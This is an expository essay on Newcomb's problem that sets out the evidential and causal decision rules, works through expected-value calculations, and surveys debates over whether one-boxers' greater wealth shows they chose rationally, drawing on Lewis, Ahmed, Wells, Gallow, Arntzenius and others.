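# Why causal decision theorists would not build a causal decision algorithm: acts, rules and algorithms in Newcomb's problem

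## Two decision rules, and the difference between a rule and an algorithm

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. The standard method is to give every possible outcome a value, weight that value by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each act, and pick the act with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probability belongs in the sum. Under evidential decision theory, an act is rational if learning that it has performed the act should lead the agent to expect the best outcomes, whether or not the act causes them. Under causal decision theory, an act is rational if it has the best expected effects.

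The two rules agree about most choices, because acts that go along with good outcomes usually cause them. Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which they disagree. Agents who follow the evidential rule tend to end up rich, while those who follow the causal rule tend to end up with $1,000. Causal decision theorists concede this but don't think it refutes their rule. They can even accept that an agent who expects to face this problem had better not be the kind that always does what the causal rule recommends. To accept this and still defend the causal rule, they need to distinguish a rule for judging acts from the process an agent uses to choose them.

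### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the player and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

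| | Forecast was one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast was two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that he wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and that both boxes were opaque in his version. Later writers give a figure, and 99% is a convenient choice that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) also use in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

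The exact conditions of Newcomb's problem matter, and the statistician Radford Neal sets them out most fully in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026). In his version, the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, and it fixes the contents of the box before the player starts to deliberate. The player then has ample time to think and may change her mind. She plays once, cares only about the money, and knows how accurate the predictor is. Nothing she thinks or does at the moment of choice can change what is in the box. Neal adds that nothing she knows about herself, including which way she is leaning, should alter her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. If she could already infer the forecast from her leaning, her final choice would give her no further evidence about it, and the evidential case for one-boxing would vanish.

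"Right 99% of the time" is also ambiguous. Neal takes it to mean that the forecast is correct with probability 0.99 given that the player takes one box, and with probability 0.99 given that she takes both. An overall success rate of 99% doesn't guarantee this. If 990 out of 1,000 players take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts "both" is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong about every one-boxer, so each of them gets nothing.

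### The argument from dominance

In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. The opaque box is already full or empty, and in each case the player who takes both boxes gets whatever is in it plus the contents of the clear box. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

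Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance also depends on how the columns of Newcomb's table are defined. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays more in the first column ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and two-boxing pays more in the second ($1,001,000 against nothing), so neither act dominates.

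Readers of *Scientific American* disagreed about which table the player should trust. Nozick went through their letters for Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both (the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up). Many of the writers argued that dominance is safe only if each state has the same probability whichever act one chooses, which is false of "full" and "empty". Nozick had formulated that principle in his original essay but rejected it, because an act can change how probable a state looks to the agent without influencing the state, and he thought influence was what mattered.

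### The two calculations

The evidential value of an act A weights each outcome by the probability of the state S given that the agent performs A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the value of doing A when S holds, and the sum runs over the possible states, in this case "full" and "empty". With a predictor that is 99% accurate:

- V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
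- V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The evidential rule favours one-boxing by $979,000.

The causal value replaces the conditional probability with the probability that S would hold were the agent to perform A:

U(A) = Σ P(if A were performed, S would hold) × u(A, S)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. Other versions agree with it about Newcomb's problem. The encyclopedia's example of a coin with an unknown bias shows why the two probabilities can differ. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it has no effect on the next toss. Causal modellers write the same contrast as E[U | A], the average payoff among agents who in fact do A, versus E[U | do(A)], the average payoff if somebody intervened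 to set the act to A. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines the two rules this way, but adds that each agent works from its own model of those averages.

In Newcomb's problem the act has no influence on the forecast, so the probability q that the box would be full is the same whichever act the player considers.

- U(one box) = q × $1,000,000
- U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

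Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q, which is the dominance argument again in the form of an expected value.

A player who is sure that she will take both boxes should also be 99% sure that the opaque box is empty, so her q is 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000 on both the causal and the evidential calculations, but they disagree about one-boxing. It is worth $990,000 on the evidential calculation and only $10,000 on her causal one, because the opaque box is probably empty and would still be empty if she left the clear one behind.

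### How good the predictor has to be

The evidential argument does not need anything close to 99%. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both acts. One-boxing then has an evidential value of R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000. One-boxing is ahead when

2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, that is, when R > 0.5005.

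At an accuracy of exactly 50.05%, both acts are worth $500,500. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is therefore enough for the two rules to give different answers. At 90%, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Many of the letter-writers in Gardner's column had found the same cutoff, and Nozick noted that it assumes each extra dollar is worth as much to the player as the last. If the accuracy differs between the two acts, one-boxing is worth more when the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability of a full box given two-boxing by more than $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or one in a thousand.

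The causal comparison does not depend on R. Some philosophers hold that a player facing a perfect predictor should take one box, because the choice is then between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that a player who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

Doubt about the set-up can change what the causal rule recommends. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, and only the opaque one if they could not rule out some influence. On the figures above, the causal rule agrees with them even when the doubt is slight. Suppose the player gives a probability c to the hypothesis that her choice controls what is in the box, with 99% reliability. If the hypothesis is true, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing;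 if it is false, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. One-boxing wins once c exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about one in a thousand. A player who seriously suspected a trapdoor under the opaque box should therefore take only that box, whichever rule she follows. The causal case for two-boxing depends heavily on the stipulation that the choice has no influence at all on the contents.

Neal thinks the stipulation fails for predictors that are almost never wrong, because he thinks such a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, the player could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she was the simulation, her choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. He concludes that the causal rule then recommends taking one box. He defends two-boxing for cruder predictors that work from statistical patterns, which he argues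 someone could build today.

### Judging an act and producing one

Both formulas test acts by sorting an agent's options into rational and irrational ones, given its beliefs and values. Neither includes instructions for making the choice. Moral philosophers call this kind of test a criterion of rightness and distinguish it from a decision procedure, which is the process an agent actually follows. For agents that may be machines, "decision rule" and "decision algorithm" are handier names for the same pair.

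William MacAskill (2019) explains the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who relied on that standard alone would not do well, because every option for the first move looks the same by it. Good players follow rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on and valuing a rook above a bishop. These rules don't define winning, so a player who breaks one and delivers checkmate has still won.

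MacAskill makes the same distinction in ethics. Act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. A person could meet that standard in every choice without having heard of it. MacAskill suggests that someone who tries to apply it directly could do less good as a result, because people may start to see her as using others as means to an end and stop cooperating with her.

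That reason differs in kind from the chess player's. A chess player needs rules of thumb because nobody can search far enough ahead. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfectly by looking for forced mates. More computing power would not help the utilitarian, because other people respond to how she makes decisions as well as to what she does. Newcomb's problem resembles her case. The causal algorithm always outputs the act that causal decision theory recommends at the moment of choice, and the evidential algorithm does the same for evidential decision theory. Suppose that both run instantly and without error. The causal algorithm always selects both boxes, which is always the right choice by the causal rule. But the opaque box tends to be empty, because the predictor examined an agent that was running this algorithm.

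MacDermott and colleagues build this into their causal diagram of the problem, which has one node for the agent's act and another for the policy that produces it. The forecast depends on the policy, and no causal path leads from the act to the forecast. Changing the policy before the predictor makes its forecast may therefore change the contents of the box, but intervening on the act alone at the last second will not. They think this matters more in practice for AI systems than for people, since other agents can copy or inspect a system's code or weights.

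Newcomb's problem therefore raises two questions. The first is which act is rational now, when the box is already full or empty. The second is which algorithm to give an agent that will face the problem later. A causal decision theorist can answer both with the same rule, because giving an agent an algorithm is itself an act with effects. If the predictor has not yet made its forecast, those effects include what it puts in the box. MacAskill recommends this approach, which he calls global causal decision theory, and he sees no contradiction in a disposition that is rational to have but leads to irrational acts. His opponents disagree, holding that if the best algorithm outputs one-boxing, then one-boxing is the rational act.

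## Many players of Newcomb's problem: why two-boxers end up poorer and defend their choice

Suppose that 2,000 people play Newcomb's problem once each. Half take one box, half take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group. Of the one-boxers, 990 get a million dollars and ten get nothing, so they average $990,000. Of the two-boxers, 990 get $1,000 and ten get $1,001,000, so they average $11,000. These averages equal the evidential values of the two acts.

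Both sides accept that the one-boxers are $979,000 richer on average, but they disagree about whether this counts against the two-boxers' choice. Sorting the players by what was in their opaque box helps clarify the disagreement.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 990 players with $1,000,000 each | 10 players with $0 each | $990,000 |
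| 1,000 two-boxers | 10 players with $1,001,000 each | 990 players with $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Among players with a full box, two-boxers end up with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among players with an empty box. Two-boxers are still much poorer on average, because only 1% of them had a full box, compared with 99% of one-boxers. That difference puts one-boxers ahead by an average of $980,000, or $979,000 after subtracting the $1,000 they left in the clear box.

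Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A good drug can look harmful if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients, so a fair test compares patients who were equally sick to begin with. Causal decision theorists likewise want to compare players whose boxes were packed the same way. If every player had switched at the last second, with the boxes already packed, they would all have stayed in the same column of the table, but the one-boxers' average would have risen to $991,000 and the two-boxers' would have fallen to $10,000.

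### The argument from riches

One-boxers have long put the difference to their opponents as a taunt: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), turns the taunt into an argument with four premises, which runs as follows on the figures above. (Bales puts the two-boxers' average at $10,990, because he leaves out the clear box's $1,000 when the opaque box is full.)

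1. Players who take one box end up with $990,000 on average.
2. Players who take both boxes end up with $11,000 on average.
3. One-boxers therefore end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
4. A player knows this before she chooses.

The conclusion is that it is irrational for her to take both boxes.

Without the fourth premise, the argument would be no better than praising a lottery winner for buying a ticket. A two-boxer can't blame her poverty on that kind of bad luck, since she could see it coming. Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential rule, as saying that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us.

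Causal decision theorists accept all four premises but deny that the conclusion follows. The argument needs a further premise connecting foreseeable wealth with rational choice, and Wells examines two candidates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. One is that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. But an option's expected return, in the sense the argument needs, is the same as its evidential value, so this premise restates the evidential rule and a causal theorist has no reason to grant it.

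Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that the evidential rule gives rational advice and the causal rule doesn't. This premise doesn't assume the evidential rule, but Wells thinks it is false because there is a better explanation.

He credits that explanation to Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper, and names David Lewis and James Joyce (in a 1999 book) among those who endorsed it. Lewis wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers end up poorer because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxing, since an ordinary reward comes after an act and because of it. By the time the players chose, 990 of the two-boxers had only $1,000 in front of them and took it, while 990 of the one-boxers had $1,001,000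 in front of them and left $1,000 behind.

A two-boxer who opens an empty box may think, "If I had taken only this one, I would be a millionaire." Causal theorists deny this. *Two-boxing is irrational* reports that Gibbard and Harper insisted on a "non-backtracking" reading of such sentences, which changes the act but not the earlier forecast. On that reading, she would have had nothing. Her thought is true only if we suppose that the predictor's forecast would have been different too. According to Lewis, one-boxers rely on a different conditional, "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire." An undecided player can accept it, since learning that she had taken one box would lead her to expect the million. But Lewis thinks a choice should depend on what each act would cause.

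### Blue eyes and fair coins

Wells illustrates the causal explanation with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes and amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the observer looked only at the player's eyes the day before and put in the million if they were blue. Every month, a blue-eyed player takes one box and a green-eyed player takes both. They forget each round before the next, so each choice feels like a single play. The blue-eyed player usually makes a million and the green-eyed player $1,000. Nobody would conclude that the green-eyed player should leave the $1,000 behind, since that would make him even poorer.

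Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan. The predictor fills the box for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Like the blue-eyed player, the one-boxers were rich because of a property they had, and they would have been $1,000 richer if they had taken both boxes.

Wells still accepts that wealth can sometimes show who chose well. In another of his games, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and the player can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. People who take it for free gain $1,000 a month on average, and people who buy it lose $2,000. The buyers' poverty shows that they chose badly, because the coin gave everyone the same chances. Wells trusts a comparison of wealth only when the players had equal opportunities, which they don't have in Newcomb's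 problem.

The parallel with Bluecomb is less damaging to one-boxers than it looks. The players in Bluecomb know the colour of their own eyes, so they learn nothing new about the box from their choice, and they should take both boxes under the evidential rule too. A player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice may be the best evidence about it that she will ever get. Bluecomb shows that wealth can be a misleading sign of who chose well when some people were better placed than others. An evidentialist can accept that and still deny that the 2,000 players were differently placed in any way that matters.

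### Why Lewis thought neither side could win

Lewis wanted both sides to agree on the weaker claim that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded with regret that one-boxers can consistently deny even this.

In his argument, the predictor announces that from now on it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational by the *evidential* rule. If that choice is one-boxing, the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. Taking one box is then strong evidence of a million, which makes one-boxing rational by the evidential rule. If the irrational choice is two-boxing, two-boxers get the million and the thousand as well, which makes two-boxing rational. If the two acts tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then ahead by $1,000, so the acts don't tie. All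 three possibilities lead to a contradiction, so there can be no such game.

Some who discussed this with Lewis thought that a player could escape the contradiction by reasoning, "I'm going to do the rational thing, so there is no million for me, so I may as well take both." Lewis answered that a player who is still deliberating can't reason from certainty about what she will do, because once she is certain, she has stopped deliberating.

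A choice that is irrational under the evidential rule can therefore make people rich only unexpectedly, while Newcomb's predictor openly enriches people whose choice is irrational under the causal rule. This difference follows from how the evidential rule is defined, although it looks like a point in the rule's favour. The rule always selects the act with the highest expected return for those who perform it, so it can't, at the moment of choice, select an act whose performers expect less. Lewis called the outcome a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing while one-boxers can consistently think that they prove a great deal.

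### Who had the same opportunity?

In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed replies that the causal theorist groups the players by the wrong criterion. He agrees that a two-boxer does as well as she could with the boxes in front of her, but he thinks this "looks beside the point". He cares about what players could foresee from the information they had when they chose. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who favours two-boxing, goes through Ahmed's argument in a blog post that borrows Lewis's title, *Why ain'cha rich?*

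This gives Ahmed a test for when two people face the same choice. They must have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. All 2,000 players pass, because none of them knew what was in the opaque box. So they had the same opportunity by Ahmed's standard, and the one-boxers could expect to do far better with it. The two players in Bluecomb fail the test because each knows a different fact about his own eyes.

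The test also deals with an awkward case for one-boxers, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper and in which both boxes are transparent. One player, Fred, sees a million in one box and $1,000 in the other, and takes only the million. Another player sees an empty box and $1,000, and takes the $1,000. Fred ends up much richer, although he should have taken the extra $1,000 under both the causal and the evidential rules. If wealth alone proved rationality, Fred would have chosen better than the other player, who did the best she could. Ahmed can reply that the two players saw different things and so faced different choices.

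Schwarz thinks that this rescue assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Ahmed uses a choice's evidential value to measure what a player can "foresee" from it. But a causal theorist with the same information would expect two-boxing to leave her $1,000 better off than one-boxing. Treating evidential value as the correct measure of what a player can expect already assumes the evidential rule.

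Statistics about who ends up richer don't depend on any particular way of calculating expectations, so one-boxers could appeal to those alone. But as Schwarz points out, this kind of argument would justify too much. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. To rule out such cases, one-boxers must say which comparisons count, which again means choosing a standard that their opponents reject.

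Schwarz is equally critical of his own side. He would compare only players who share everything relevant that lies outside their control, including the contents of the box. In that comparison, two-boxers always come out $1,000 ahead. Ahmed complains in a footnote that nobody can justify grouping players this way without begging the question. Schwarz agrees and says he has no neutral argument for it.

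Bales reaches the same deadlock when he tries to state a neutral standard. He suggests that a comparison is fair only if the players' circumstances are the same except for their decision and whatever that decision makes a difference to. Both sides could accept this wording, but they disagree about what "makes a difference" means. If it means "causes", the contents of the box should be the same for everyone in the comparison, which requires the sorted table. If it means "is evidence for", the contents may differ between players, and the overall averages are the ones to compare. Ordinary speech seems to favour the causal meaning, but Bales won't let causal theorists rely on that, because whether to use the causal meaning is the point in dispute.

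A game in which the opportunities are equal on any reading could break the deadlock. Wells and Weatherson have each described games in which evidential players foreseeably end up poorer than causal players. Ahmed's reply to Wells, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, disputes Wells's example and offers another in which causal players do worse.

### A chip in the player's head

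Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives another argument against the idea of a missing opportunity, using an example from debates about free will. Jones is about to vote by pressing button M for McCain or button O for Obama. A neurosurgeon named Black wants him to vote for Obama and has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones can't decide to press M unless a certain neural pattern appears a few seconds earlier, and if the chip detects the pattern, Black will make him vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, so Black does nothing and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers hold that Jones was responsible for his vote even though he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

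Ahmed then changes the payoffs and supposes that Jones knows the setup. Pressing O now pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. Black can no longer interfere with Jones's choice, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black will send Jones a million dollars whichever button he presses. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box and pressing O to taking both. Jones presses O, collects $1,000, and protests that he never had an opportunity to get more.

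Ahmed answers that Jones had an opportunity to press M, since nobody was stopping him. But Jones had no opportunity to press M *without* getting the million, because Black was standing by to make sure anyone who pressed M got it, just as he had stood by to prevent a vote for McCain. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

The causal theorist can reply that a player has an opportunity to get something if and only if he would have got it by taking one of his options, with everything that his choice doesn't affect left as it was. Jones had no opportunity to get the million in this sense, because the pattern did not appear and so pressing M would not have got it for him. But in the same sense he did have an opportunity to vote for McCain in the original story, because Black was not in fact interfering. Ahmed accepts this, and claims only that anyone who says that Black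 took away Jones's chance to vote for McCain can't also say that Jones lacked a chance at the million in the version with the money.

A causal theorist can give up the usual verdict about the vote without changing her decision theory. Her defence must then rely on the causal sense of "opportunity", and Ahmed doubts that a lack of opportunity in that sense is always an excuse. He borrows a case from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the clear box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed is inclined to blame anyone who takes both boxes.

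Many readers will share that reaction, but it is weak evidence against the causal rule. As with the suspected trapdoor under the opaque box, a slight doubt about the set-up is enough to make the causal rule favour one box, and when the choice is between a stick of gum and a million lives, almost any doubt is enough. Most people would have some doubt, so their reluctance to take the gum may have little to do with which rule they accept.

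### Wealth created and wealth held

If the causal theorist won't judge players by how rich they end up, she must explain how rational choice and money are connected. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) develops an explanation in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Like Wells, Chloe starts out thinking that a fair comparison must equalise opportunities. She proposes taking the long run that a player who keeps making the same choice should expect to face, and asking whether the other choice would have paid more in that same run. It would have for one-boxers but not for two-boxers, so only two-boxing passes the test.

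Erica objects with a game that has a black door and a white door. The predictor puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to open, and it is right 80% of the time. If Chloe always opens the black door, she should expect to average $20 a game, when the white door would have averaged $80 in the same games. The same is true with the colours swapped. Both choices therefore fail Chloe's test, although she has to open one of the doors.

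Chloe next tries judging strategies, such as opening each door half the time. But the predictor can still foresee which door she opens on a given occasion, so this strategy also averages $20. She also can't put a rival strategy in the same position, because how often the money is behind each door depends on how often she opens it. A rival who opened the doors in different proportions could face the same run only by being less predictable than she is. To keep the comparison fair, Chloe suggests treating both players as unpredictable.

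That idea fails in another game. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if it expected her to take X. The predictor is right 90% of the time. The strategy that Chloe's theory recommends takes X seven times out of eight and averages $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and averages $20. Chloe's only reply is that she would have done as well as anyone if the predictor had been unable to foresee her choices. She admits that this doesn't help, since it can foresee them, and she stops looking for a single run in which to compare herself with Erica.

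In its place she proposes to judge players by how much money their choices add. For a choice between A and an alternative B, the amount that A earns is

earned(A) = Σ P(S | A) × [u(A, S) − u(B, S)]

The probabilities are the same as in the evidential rule, but here they weight the difference between what A pays in each state and what B would have paid in that state. Chloe calls a choice irrational if the alternative would have earned more by this measure. The results for the 2,000 players are as follows.

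| | Average received | Average if all of them had switched | Earned by the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $990,000 | $991,000 | −$1,000 |
| Two-boxers | $11,000 | $10,000 | +$1,000 |

Chloe compares the one-boxer to an heir. We judge an investor by how his decisions changed his fortune, not by how much he inherited, and she argues that the one-boxer's decision left hers smaller than it could have been. Erica asks why they can't just measure how much a player's fortune goes up when she chooses, since hers went up by a million. Chloe answers with a version in which the predictor pays the million, if there is one, into the player's bank account the day before she decides whether to take the $1,000. In that version, Erica's fortune doesn't change when she leaves the $1,000 behind. Both women think the two versions are alike in every way that matters, so the timing of the payment shouldn't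 affect how much a choice has earned.

The new measure gives a sensible answer about the doors, where each choice gives up $60 on average and either is permissible, but it won't persuade a committed one-boxer. Erica thinks she deserves credit for the millions because leaving the thousands behind is evidence that the millions are there, while Chloe gives credit only for what a choice causes. Bales found the same disagreement in "makes a difference", and Gallow ends the conversation without settling it.

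The proposal also has a drawback, which Chloe sees when she returns to the envelopes. A player who takes X averages $10 but could have had $20 from Y, so she gives up $10. A player who takes Y gets $20 but could have averaged $90 from X, so she gives up $70. Chloe's measure therefore requires a player to take X, even though people who take Y end up twice as rich. Chloe accepts this. She thinks being rational can leave people poor, even in the long run and even when they foresee it.

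Each two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can at least say that they took all the money available. Chloe can't defend her advice about the envelopes this way, because nine out of ten people who follow it open X and find it empty, when they could have had $20 by taking Y.

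## Bets and illnesses: cases in which the evidential rule ends up poorer

If foreseeable poverty counts against a decision rule, a game in which evidential players foreseeably lose money should trouble one-boxers as much as Newcomb's problem troubles two-boxers. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) used a game about baseball to turn the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against the evidential rule.

### A bet on baseball

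Mary will bet on a long series of games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

With nothing else to go on, both rules favour betting on the Yankees. That bet is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But just before Mary chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose her bet, but not which team will win.

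Suppose that Mary follows the evidential rule and hears that she will lose her bet. Betting on the Yankees would then lose her $2 and betting on the Red Sox only $1, so she backs the Red Sox. If she hears that she will win, betting on the Yankees would gain her $1 and betting on the Red Sox $2, so she backs the Red Sox again. She therefore backs them in every game. She loses $1 nine times out of ten and gains $2 the other time, for an average loss of 70 cents.

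A causal bettor works from the chances of each team winning, because her bet has no effect on the game. Arntzenius assumes that she has no opinion about which bet she will make. On that assumption, neither "you will win" nor "you will lose" is evidence for either team. The expected value of betting on the Yankees stays at $0.70 and that of the other bet at −$0.70, so she always backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

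Arntzenius also describes a gambler who gets no announcement but divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet". The gambler mistakenly treats the Red Sox bet as dominant because it pays $1 more in both, overlooking that bets on the Yankees win far more often. Mary knows this, but once she has heard the announcement, her evidential calculation includes only one of those two possibilities.

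Arntzenius says the gambler goes wrong because winning and losing are correlated with the choice of bet. This is awkward for a two-boxer, because a full box is also correlated with one-boxing. He admits this and asks only that people avoid reasoning from correlated states in normal circumstances, but he still divides Newcomb's problem into cases by what is in the box.

### Which bets to compare

In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. They base the first objection on Michael Dummett's discussion of when a person can coherently believe that causes work backwards in time. Sorting 1,000 games by what each bettor hears shows why the choice of population matters.

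| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential bettor (Red Sox) | 100 games at +$2 | 900 games at −$1 | −$0.70 |
| Causal bettor (Yankees) | 900 games at +$1 | 100 games at −$2 | +$0.70 |

The evidential bettor does $1 better in each column but worse overall, because she hears the good news in only 100 games. Among the 2,000 players of Newcomb's problem, it was the causal players who did better in each column but worse overall.

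Wells rejects evidential decision theory but thinks that this objection to Arntzenius succeeds. Before the announcement, Mary expects a bet on the Yankees to pay more, and the evidential rule favours that bet. The rule favours the Red Sox only after the announcement, when she expects that bet to pay more. She never chooses a bet that she expects to do worse, so she can't foresee her loss from the information she has when she chooses.

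Schwarz grants that the loss isn't foreseeable in this sense, but he objects, as he does about Newcomb's problem, that this sense of "foreseeable" already assumes the evidential rule. A rule that maximises evidential value can't fail a test that measures evidential value. Someone who watched the 1,000 games would see one bettor $700 up and the other $700 down, and one-boxers cite the same kind of observation as evidence against two-boxing.

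Ahmed's position is at least consistent. He compares only people who have the same information, so he groups the bettors by what they have heard but doesn't divide the Newcomb players. However, the bare statistics don't support him in the baseball game, so he can no longer claim that they favor his view.

The causal bettor also has a problem if she knows which rule she follows. Suppose she expects to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose. She should infer that the Red Sox will win, and since the causal rule favours the Yankees only while she gives them more than a two-thirds chance, she should switch to the Red Sox. But if she then expects to back the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win, so the rule favours the Yankees again. Wells thinks she might go back and forth forever.

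Wells tried to repair the example by letting both bettors pay a small fee, before the series starts, to silence the predictor. The evidential bettor pays, but so does a causal bettor who foresees that she will waver, and she ends up no better off. To show that the evidential rule leaves its followers poorer, Wells needed a game in which the causal advice stays the same whatever the player believes about herself.

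### Paying not to look at a light

Part of the design comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the player may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidential player who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking is a sign that the box is empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. This is odd, but if the fee is small, she still ends up richer than the causal player, who looks and takes both boxes.

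Arntzenius traces this kind of behaviour to the conditional probabilities in the evidential formula. A person's present probability of rain should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after hearing the forecast, but her probability of an outcome *given an act* need not average out. She can therefore know in advance that any news she gets will change her mind about what to do in the same direction.

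Wells's new game uses this. As in his earlier game, a coin toss determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the player can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor forecasts that she will take the box for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor forecasts that she will buy the box. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. The player can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

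Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and the player buys the box, it must contain the cheque, because the predictor always turns the light off for a buyer whose box holds the bill. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, it contains the cheque with probability only two thirds. Similar reasoning when the light is off gives the following evidential values.

| | Light on | Light off |
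|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Whatever the light shows, an evidential player who looks will therefore pay $3,000 for a box she could have had for nothing. But before she looks, she thinks buying the box is worth −$2,000 on average and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She foresees that she would buy it if she looked, so she pays $2,000 to keep the light hidden and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a month on average. Wells derives the same choices with a predictor that is 99% accurate.

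The causal player knows that taking the box for free leaves her $3,000 better off whatever is inside. Her beliefs about her own choice don't change that, so she has no reason to waver or pay the fee. She gains $1,000 a month on average. Wells argues that she and the evidential player had equal opportunities, because a fair coin filled the box before the predictor did anything.

One reply is that the evidential player would do just as well if she could commit herself to taking the box for free after looking. Wells agrees, but points out that the causal player can't commit herself either and still makes money, so this inability can't explain why only the evidential player loses. He adds that if an evidential player could ensure that she followed the causal rule in this game, the evidential rule would recommend doing so. The evidential rule is therefore sometimes self-effacing, meaning that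 it can recommend not running the algorithm that always follows it.

Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem for which his claim is true. He extracts four possible problems from the example and argues that evidential players do at least as well as causal players in each. The main complaint, as Weatherson (2024) reports it in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, is that the comparison is unfair because each player knows at the first stage which rule she will follow at the second, so the two players have different evidence about what will happen.

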